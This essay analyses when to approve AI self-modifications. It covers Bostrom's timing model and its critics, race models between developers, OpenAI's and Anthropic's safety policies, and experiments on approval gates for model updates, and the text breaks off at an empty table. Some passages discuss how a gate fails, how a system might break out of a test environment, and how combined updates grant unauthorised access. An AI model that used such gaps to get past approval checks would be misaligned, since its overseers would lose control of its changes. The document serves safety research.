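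The results also depend on people continuing to die at today's rate. If medicine without AGI cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the 1.3-year pause would become 6.3 years. Bostrom includes this case but does not estimate how likely it is. A reader criticised this omission in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

### Future generations

Bostrom's figures count only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, pointing out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the well-being of people in the far future matters greatly. Häggström considers it reckless to postpone the analysis of future generations, because a disaster might come before anyone completes it.

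Even modest concern for future people lengthens the optimal delay. A participant in the online discussion reran the simplest model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With an initial risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

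The delay is longer still if the only aim is to prevent extinction, because ordinary deaths then no longer count as a reason to hurry. Other threats to humanity's survival still do. If those threats amounted to 0.1% a year, an invented figure, the best time to launch in the same case would be after about 29 years, when the AI risk was below 1%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues more generally that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

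Bostrom replies that concern for existing people is one part of a plausible ethical view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He does not endorse this concern as the whole of ethics, and has written other papers from the perspective of future generations. He also argues that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than everyone who might ever live.

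Participants in the discussion disagreed about how far this defence holds. One asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, although it would shorten nobody's life. Another argued that if all potential future people counted fully, their numbers would make the interests of everyone alive today negligible. Both points can be right, and they leave a wide range of possible weights for future people between zero and full. The 11-year result shows that, in that case, a weight near the bottom of the range is enough to rule out a rapid launch.

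### The right to impose the risk

Häggström also doubts that people value their own lives as the model assumes. He suggests that most would be baffled by an offer of a chance to live to 1,000 in return for a substantial risk of being killed in 2030. Bostrom allows for some aversion to such gambles, but only a little. In the main version of his model, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, discounted and adjusted for quality.

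A developer or government might not have the right to launch advanced AI even if doing so would raise everyone's life expectancy. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

One exchange in the online discussion shows that a threshold based on average life expectancy can settle little. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter replied that the 97% threshold would then permit killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find abhorrent.

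Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were equally good or bad. He responded to the surgery comparison by saying that people can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are not fully legitimate.

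This answer defends the calculation, but Häggström's objection still applies to anyone who would act on it without asking the people at risk. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. About 170,000 people die each day, so at the current rate some 680 million would die during an 11-year delay, and a successful launch might have prevented many of those deaths. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch. They could express that preference in a worldwide vote, but not if one company made the decision.

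### Lessons for a single self-modification

The relation between safety progress and delay also holds for much smaller decisions. The ten-round change in the worked example on waiting has a 30% chance of being bad. Suppose nobody can undo it after adoption, but developers can keep repairing it beforehand. If each round of repairs removes 10% of the remaining risk, the operator should adopt the change after four rounds, which raises its average value from 1 to about 2.5. If each round removes only 1%, the operator should adopt it immediately, and if each removes 90%, after one round.

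If the operator can notice and undo a bad change after one round, immediate adoption is best even when repairs remove 10% of the risk per round. Gans's argument for learning through use suits reversible changes, while Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption suits changes that people or other software will come to depend on.

The high risks that Bostrom finds acceptable for launching advanced AI do not apply to approving self-modifications. He assumes that everyone will die within decades if nothing changes, and that success is worth 35 times as much as the status quo. An operator who keeps an old prompt for another month usually loses only a month of modest improvement. The launch is also a one-time decision. If a system went through ten self-modifications, each with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 13% chance of surviving them all.

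The advice to build quickly and pause before deployment resembles a gate that lets an agent generate candidate modifications freely but tests each one thoroughly before use. This approach works if candidates can do no harm until the operator adopts them. That assumption is reasonable for a prompt edit in a sealed test environment, but riskier for a system that may be able to break out.

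## How rivals change the cost of a slow approval

Most of the calculations so far assumed that one decision-maker controls the timing. When several developers compete, a developer that approves changes slowly can also lose customers or a technical lead to a rival. Each developer may therefore approve changes quickly, even though all of them would do better if everyone slowed down.

### A race between two developers

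Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Each can approve self-modifications slowly or fast. A developer that is fast while the other is slow takes the whole prize, and otherwise they split it. Each fast developer adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs both of them 20. These are one developer's average results:

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 5 | −2 |
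| **Fast** | 8 | 1 |

A developer gains 3 by being fast, whatever the rival does. So both choose speed and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Being fast gets a developer 5 more of the prize but adds 10% of its own disaster loss, so it is worthwhile only if that loss is below 50. If the loss is 60, being slow is the best choice whatever the rival does. A slow developer gets 5 rather than 4 against a slow rival, and −6 rather than −7 against a fast one.

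The crossover is the extra prize from speed divided by the extra risk. If each fast developer added a 20% risk, the crossover would fall from 50 to 25. If instead the slower developer kept 4 of the 10, being fast would gain a developer only 1, and the crossover would fall to 10. A third developer can raise the crossover. One fast developer facing two slow rivals gains 6.7, so a loss of 60 is no longer enough to keep all three slow. Harm to the public doesn't change the crossover unless the law makes developers pay for it.

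The example also assumes that every fast developer adds to the risk. If instead the first one creates the whole 10% and the second adds nothing, a developer facing a fast rival gains 5 by being fast too, at no extra risk. Speed is then the better choice even if a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Both developers will still stay slow if the loss exceeds 50 and each trusts the other to do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the race to artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hit every competitor whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A larger possible mistake normally makes waiting more valuable, but it can fail to do so when a rival may make the mistake anyway.

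### How many rivals there are and what they know

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

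If losing is worth nothing and all teams know each other's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team. With any more, the second team could overtake it by taking less care. If no team knows any capability, including its own, nobody can tell when the race is close, and all choose the same level of safety. The following risks come from solving the model when capabilities range from 0 to 4:

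| Number of teams | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Disaster risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, because the leader's advantage tends to be smaller, and when teams have more information, because those in a close race know that they must hurry.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Both firms race when the risk is low and "pace" when it is high, waiting for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm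 expects of the other.

Both firms do better by pacing than by racing if the risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up by pacing. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If both firms keep pace with safety research, they give up 5% growth a year, so pacing is better for both if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5% a year.

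Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Information shows Armstrong's teams how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains less by racing ahead if it expects its rival to notice.

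### When penalties for speed help

Han and colleagues studied when regulators should penalise unsafe speed, using a model they introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). In the model, developers work through many rounds towards a final prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p a disaster wipes out its own gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that do well.

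If the final prize is large, these rules give two boundaries. When everyone is unsafe, developers earn s(1 − p) times as much per round as when everyone is safe. Safety is therefore better for them as a group if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one. When half the developers are unsafe, the unsafe ones do better until p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

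| Chance of disaster | What developers choose | Effect of a penalty for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed, which is also better for them as a group | Lowers their welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Speed, although safety would be better for the group | Can help |
| Above 78% | Safety | Unnecessary |

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this work, warns that penalising all unsafe developers can lower welfare in a short race by over-regulating useful innovation. In the two-developer example, each fast developer causes the pair an average loss of 4, so a ban on speed would likewise do more harm than good if that developer's users gained more than 4 from earlier improvements. But Han's boundaries count only developers' gains. If disasters also hurt other people, penalties would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

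*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a similar game. Two developers who are always safe get 59 each, and two who are always unsafe get 68 each if they avoid disaster, so both do better being safe if the chance of disaster exceeds 13%. But a developer can get 121.6 by being unsafe against a safe rival, so safety is the better choice against that rival only if the chance is at least 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, the chance must exceed 92%. In the experiment, falling behind also led to unsafe choices. A slow approval could therefore backfire if it put a developer behind and made it less careful about later approvals.

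### How much faster a race might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts illustrative numbers on this effect. The model covers AI companies' progress from a system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Waiting a month allows more safety research but delays the gains and may let a rival win.

A company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the value lost by receiving the gains later. A company racing two others requires a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because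 the company ignores the danger its speed adds for the other two, and 7.5 arise from its chance to win the prize from them.

| Scenario | Length of this period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 69 months | 6% |

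These figures rest on assumptions about the strength of competition, not measurements of it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The common rule also maximises the companies' joint value and leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. Bostrom's timing model, which counts deaths that AI might prevent, gives a reason to think this loss could be large.

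### What developers promise if rivals go ahead

Some developers' safety policies depend explicitly on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on the clause about rivals.

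The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little risk. This happens in the version of the two-developer example where only the first fast developer creates risk. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead the whole industry to loosen its safeguards, though OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit this.

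Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put required safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that a lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. For AI that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the policy now makes two commitments to delay:

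- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

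If rivals with such models go ahead without strong safeguards, neither commitment requires Anthropic to wait. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Its firmest commitments do not cover a close race with careless rivals, where the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse.

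There is less evidence about whether competition has already weakened testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition may explain this, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, and the shorter reviews were not necessarily weaker.

Developers also sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that more than 100 technical staff will move to projects that include alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days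 after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position. Anthropic's shares still rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but the rise does not show how much the delay will eventually hurt it.

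### The price of a week's delay

The cost of these delays depends on how fast AI is progressing. The evaluation organisation METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

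The time a leading developer can pause before a rival catches up is the size of its lead divided by the rival's pace. If a rival needs 12 weeks to catch up, a one-week test uses up a twelfth of the lead. If the rival's pace doubles, the same test uses up a sixth. The faster the leader improves, the sooner it recovers from a pause. A developer that improves twice as fast as its rival can make up for a six-week pause in another six weeks. At 1.4 times the rival's pace it needs 15 weeks, and at the same pace it never regains the lost ground. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate alone does not show whether a pause now loses the company more or less ground to rivals than before.

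Faster progress also shortens the time an improvement stays useful. Suppose the gain from a good self-modification equals the loss from a bad one, and rivals make the change obsolete after 26 weeks. A decisive one-week test gives up 1/26 of the possible gain. By the earlier formula for waiting, L/(cG + L), the developer should skip the test only if it is already 96% sure that the change is good. If progress doubles in speed and the change lasts 13 weeks, this threshold falls only to 93%, so a week of testing is still worthwhile for most irreversible changes.

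The calculation changes if being first has lasting effects. If customers sign long contracts with whichever company releases an improvement first, a one-week delay might lose half the change's value. The developer should then skip the test if it is at least 67% sure of the change. How much a week's delay matters therefore depends less on the speed of progress than on whether the developer can win back what it loses during that week.

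### The argument for staying in front

Some developers argue that a careful company must stay ahead because otherwise a careless one will lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the companies they turned down often became more interested in that practice. Amodei acknowledges that leading also accelerates the field, and that the approach works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

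The 2016 racing model offers some support for this argument, since a company with a larger lead can be more cautious and still stay ahead. But the lead improves safety only if the company uses it that way, and the company may have to take risks to get the lead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company would bring a 20% risk of disaster if a careful one dropped out of the race. If the careful company races instead, it has a 60% chance of leading, but its hurried system would carry a 15% risk. Competition also raises the careless company's risk to 25%. The total risk is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 25% = 19%, slightly lower than if the careful company dropped out. If competition raises the careless company's risk to 30% instead, the total is 21%, which is worse than dropping out. The argument for racing therefore depends on how rivals react.

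*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's strategy and considers the company's safety standards too low to justify the extra speed.

Every developer can also use this argument, because each can consider itself the careful one. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic's research institute, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the "least cautious actors" catch up. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay asked which actors Anthropic meant. Unless a company can name them and show that its own precautions are better, outsiders cannot tell whether its reason for staying ahead is sound or an excuse. The argument could still be right, since some developers may be more careful than others. Axios' *AI labs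 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead.

### Making caution less expensive

A shared rule can remove the reason to race. In the original two-developer example, any penalty above 3 for being fast would make both developers choose to be slow, so neither would incur the penalty and each would gain 4 compared with the race.

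Sharing the prize can have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* considers having companies commit in advance to share extremely large profits. In the 2016 model, with two teams that know each other's capability, the disaster risk falls from 23% to 12% if a safe win by the other team is worth half as much to a team as its own win, instead of nothing.

Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, when one company alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to it. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that pausing alone would mainly shift leadership to others. Anthropic argued that for a pause to be meaningful, several leading laboratories would need to agree on when to start, when to stop and who would oversee it. Fortune (2026) reports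 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary.

Safety requirements that don't limit speed may lose part of their effect. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they would race faster in response, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. Audits could still make each system safer.

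Outside evaluators can help by showing each company what the others are doing. Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and evaluators who work inside several companies could supply some of that evidence. They can also correct a company's view of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

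Competition also limits what evaluators can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about its pace, because the details might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal. Rivals therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which may be enough to show them that a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

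Gan finds that if companies published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

A common rule need not slow every self-modification. A developer already has good reason to test carefully if a bad change would harm only its own customers and it compensates them. Requiring all its rivals to wait too would delay useful improvements and prevent little harm. Common rules are most justified for changes that could do lasting damage to people outside the company, because competition then rewards developers for moving fast while others bear much of the loss.

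## Experiments that compare approval rules

The benefit lost to a strict gate depends on its error rates. Most of the calculations so far used assumed rates, but several research groups have measured them by running different approval rules on the same kinds of proposals.

### Bio-creep

A gate can approve a series of changes that each look acceptable but together make the system worse. This happens when the gate allows each new version to be slightly worse than the last, because each approval can lower the standard for the next. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. One trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial may show that drug C is not much worse than drug B, but C may be considerably worse than A.

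Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for software that diagnoses patients. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. Some tolerance is useful, since a test can rarely prove that a measure has not fallen at all. They compared six policies:

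- Approve every update.
- Compare each update with the original version.
- Compare it with the latest approved version.
- Compare it with every earlier approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds.
- Do the same, but raise the limit whenever an update proves clearly better than its predecessors.
- Never update.

In one simulation, a series of updates slowly made the system worse. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. The first update was acceptable because one measure rose and the other fell by less than five points. The second was acceptable compared with the first, but it left both measures 1.25 points below the original. After eight updates, both were five points below the original.

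Under the policy that compared each update only with the latest version, sensitivity fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 over 200 rounds, and specificity fell almost as much. The two policies that compared each update with every earlier version stopped this decline, because the second update was worse than the original on both measures. They approved about one update per run and kept sensitivity at 0.78.

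Comparing updates only with the original also worked here, but this policy does not prevent the loss of later gains. In another simulation, updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Many of the declining versions were worse than the incumbent but better than the original, so the policy approved them. Its final sensitivity was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the policies that took later versions into account.

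### When most updates help

Feng and colleagues also simulated a developer who retrained the same model on a growing body of patient data. Most updates then helped, and the policy of never updating did far worse than all the others:

| Policy | Final sensitivity | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.958 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the original | 0.958 | 0.845 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.956 | 0.840 |
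| Compare with all, adjustable limit | 0.954 | 0.825 |
| Compare with all, fixed limit | 0.952 | 0.825 |
| Never update | 0.574 | 0.574 |

The strict policies caught up because each new model learned from all the data so far, so it included whatever an earlier, rejected model had gained. Eventually a new model was far enough ahead of the incumbent to pass. Strict gates do worse in the growth model from the earlier section, because a good change that the gate rejects there is permanently lost.

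Patients still missed out in the meantime, as average sensitivity was almost ten points lower under the strictest policies than when every update was approved. In a further simulation, each proposal improved on the currently approved version by four points, so a rejection also lowered the starting point for later proposals. Over 20 rounds, average sensitivity was 0.79 with every update approved and about 0.75 with the fixed limit.

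These policies all assume that a version that is better today will still be better later. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The gate with the fixed limit approved some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. The gap was smaller when averaged over the run, with 0.69 for the gate and 0.71 for never updating. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before relying on such a gate. They also suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

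### When the population changes

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) studies approval rules when patient populations change over time. The software could also decline to make a prediction, perhaps leaving the case to a doctor, but it incurred a fixed penalty for doing so.

No fixed approval strategy did best in all four simulations. A repeated statistical test did well when the population was stable but badly when the simulation changed the population each time the test approved something. MarkovHedge, an algorithm designed for hostile conditions, had the opposite strengths. Feng therefore built a gate that combines 12 strategies and gives more weight to those that have led to fewer errors so far. The gate matched or beat the best fixed strategy in every simulation.

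Tests on real data showed that keeping the incumbent model can also be harmful. Feng used records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. With no updates, the model's error rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on the study's scale. When the simulated developer retrained it every three months and the gate approved every update, the average error was 0.075, the lowest of any policy. The repeated test and the combined gate averaged about 0.08. On a second task, predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the average error of a model that never changed rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15, and the repeated test did best.

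Feng considers blind approval too risky in practice, even though it did best on the hospital data. The simulated developer only retrained the same kind of model on recent records, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a seriously bad proposal were approved blindly. The hospital had also shifted the dates in its records to protect patients' privacy, which probably hid some of the change over time.

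A declining incumbent lowers the threshold for accepting a change. The formula L/(G + L) assumes that keeping the incumbent brings zero. If keeping it loses K, accepting is better when

p > (L − K)/(G + L).

With G = 1, L = 4 and K = 1, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%.

### Lucky scores

Self-modifying agents often keep any edit that scores higher on a small set of test tasks. Scores vary by chance, so some of the edits they keep were merely lucky. ZayxShawn measured how often this happens by giving small language models a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be one large, known improvement among many useless edits. Another model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The approval rules were applied to each edit's results on the same 40 mathematics questions, and a separate set of 120 questions was used to check whether the edit had really helped.

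Accepting every edit that raised the score led to many false acceptances, as the first section described. A betting test that limited the probability of false acceptance to 5% for each edit accepted only the real improvement. It also used about 18% fewer test questions because it stopped as soon as the result was clear.

| Situation | Keep any higher score | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain available, medium model | +57 points | +57 points |
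| Large gain available, largest model | +54 points | +74 points |
| Smaller gain available, medium model | +18 points | +14 points |
| No large gain available, smallest model | −5 points | 0 |

The 20-point advantage with the largest model is uncertain because the looser rule was tested in only five runs, and their results varied widely. In the last row, the models' answers varied randomly. With the smallest model, the looser rule adopted about 21 edits per run, while the betting test adopted one edit in three runs.

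The four-point loss in the third row follows from how the test works. With ZayxShawn's settings, an edit needs at least eight wins to pass. On 40 questions, a gain of 57 points produces about 23 more wins than losses, but a gain of 18 points produces only about seven, so many real gains of that size will fail the test. ZayxShawn calls the test the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would do more harm than adopting a bad edit.

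The even stricter rule, which takes previous tests into account, missed the large improvement completely at a 1% error rate. With only 20 questions, it kept 41 of the 57 points. The betting test kept the full improvement in both cases.

With 120 checking questions, the smallest measurable gain was one question, or 0.8 points, so some edits that counted as false acceptances may have helped slightly.

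### Edits that break what already works

An edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks the agent used to solve. Wang and colleagues compared their gate, which weighs wins against losses task by task, with a rule that keeps any edit that raises the average. They tested both on five benchmarks with four language models, using the same software to generate the same number of proposed edits for each.

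On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, edits accepted under the looser rule broke 36.5% of the tasks the agent already solved with DeepSeek-V4. The stricter rule reduced this to zero. Edits accepted under the stricter rule broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and tied in the other. The stricter rule also had the best final score in all 20, and on LiveMath the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

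Starting from the same version, this gate accepts only edits that the looser rule would also accept. It can still end with a higher score because bad edits, once accepted, stay in the agent's instructions and later edits build on them. Wang and colleagues treat accepted edits as permanent. In the numerical integration experiment from the first section, where a later change could reverse a mistake, a light test reduced the final score by only about two points.

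Other studies of agents support the same conclusion, although they don't isolate the effect of the gate as well. *SkillCommit* (2026) reports that its tested edits corrected 24 errors on a set of airline problems and introduced none. ExpeL, an earlier method of learning from experience, also corrected 24 but introduced eight. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), simulated robots that kept only validated changes improved on sequences of skills they had never practised. A version that kept every new set of lessons lost its gain, but it also lacked a memory and several other parts.

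*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) removed one check at a time from the same system, which had a success rate of 72% with all its checks in place. Removing the trial run on held-out tasks lowered the rate by ten points, removing the check for false or contradictory advice lowered it by four, and removing the format check lowered it by two. The trial run mattered most because advice can read well and still make an agent perform worse.

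### Lifetime limits and small gains

A gate can be stricter by testing each change more thoroughly or by limiting errors over the whole run. Wu and colleagues tested both on the integration problems. One gate used a long test with a 5% error limit for each change, and another the same test with a 5% risk budget for the whole run. Neither made a false acceptance in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. Their final scores were 77.68% and 77.66%, and the risk budget required 8% more comparisons. The long test therefore accounted for all of the improvement over the light test and most of the extra work.

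The risk budget did worse in simulations with smaller effects. A quarter of proposals brought a large gain, a fifth brought a gain of 0.05, 30% had no effect, and the rest did harm of 0.10. The two gates again used the same test, with at most 512 comparisons per proposal. These are averages over 2,000 runs:

| Size of the large gains | Limit on errors | Runs with a false acceptance | Good changes adopted per run | Final score |
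|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for each change | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | 5% for the run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | 5% for each change | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% for the run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

With gains of 0.10, the risk budget eliminated about three-quarters of the improvement. The gate with a limit for each change adopted one harmful change in 2,000 runs, and the risk budget adopted none. The risk budget avoided that single loss of 0.10 but gave up 0.09 of improvement per run, or about 180 in total.

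In another version of the simulation, a higher score made large improvements more likely in later rounds, so missed gains also reduced later opportunities. With large gains of 0.25, this increased the difference between the gates' final scores from 0.049 to 0.079.

Both gates missed most of the good proposals, partly because the betting test is poorly suited to small gains, as the earlier calculations showed. Even with gains of 0.25 and a limit for each change, the gate adopted only about 30% of the good proposals.

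Collecting more evidence can be easy, as Wu and colleagues showed with an image classifier. They trained several versions with different settings and tested two candidates on 25,000 randomly drawn images each. The first candidate's accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher than the incumbent's, and the gate adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, it was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent.

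Each test took about half a minute of computing, while training all the versions took more than four hours. Even a test nine times as long would have added little to the total computing time. Two decisions are too few to estimate error rates, but they show that rejecting an uncertain change sometimes sacrifices almost no benefit.

### Judging a change without running it

The gates described so far ran each candidate and compared the results. Scrivens instead tested 18 gates designed to predict from a robot controller's 240 parameters whether a changed version would avoid obstacles. About 19% of the random changes were safe, but none of the gates could both keep the total risk finite and continue to accept safe changes.

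One gate, a small neural network trained on 200 examples, accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. When Scrivens retrained it every 50 steps, it soon rejected every change. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly but still accepted unsafe changes about four-fifths as often as safe ones.

Part of this failure comes from the definition of success, under which any gate with a constant error rate fails over an endless run, however low the rate. In an artificial test where safe and unsafe changes were easier to tell apart, the best gate accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it still counted as a failure. In the growth model with gains and losses of 2%, a gate with those rates would produce net growth when more than about 18% of proposals were good. Such a gate would be useful when errors are recoverable but dangerous when they are not.

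The gates also had poor evidence. Scrivens tried three other gates that could run each changed controller in full. Over 200 steps, one accepted 37 safe changes and another accepted 78, and neither accepted any unsafe ones. The verifier described earlier accepted none, because changes of this size fall outside its verified region.

The verifier's advantage was speed. It checked a change in 0.01 milliseconds, while running the controller took 410 milliseconds. But running 200 controllers would still take less than a minute and a half, so running each one would have made more sense for this robot. The verifier would be more useful if each trial took days or could injure someone.

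The verifier can also make mistakes when it relies on an estimated bound instead of a proven one. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, Scrivens moved the verified region ten times in each of five runs. In one run, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. Without obstacles, the safety margin roughly doubled as the arm improved, largely because Scrivens defined safety in this task as a minimum level of performance, so any improvement also made the arm safer.

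### Changes that are unsafe together

Two changes can each pass a careful test and still cause harm together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a list of people who may use an agent's stored bank accounts, and another stores a new account. Each is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

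Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in agents whose memory, instructions and tools could all change, using updates that nobody had designed to cause harm. They counted a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and each update on its own kept it safe and useful.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
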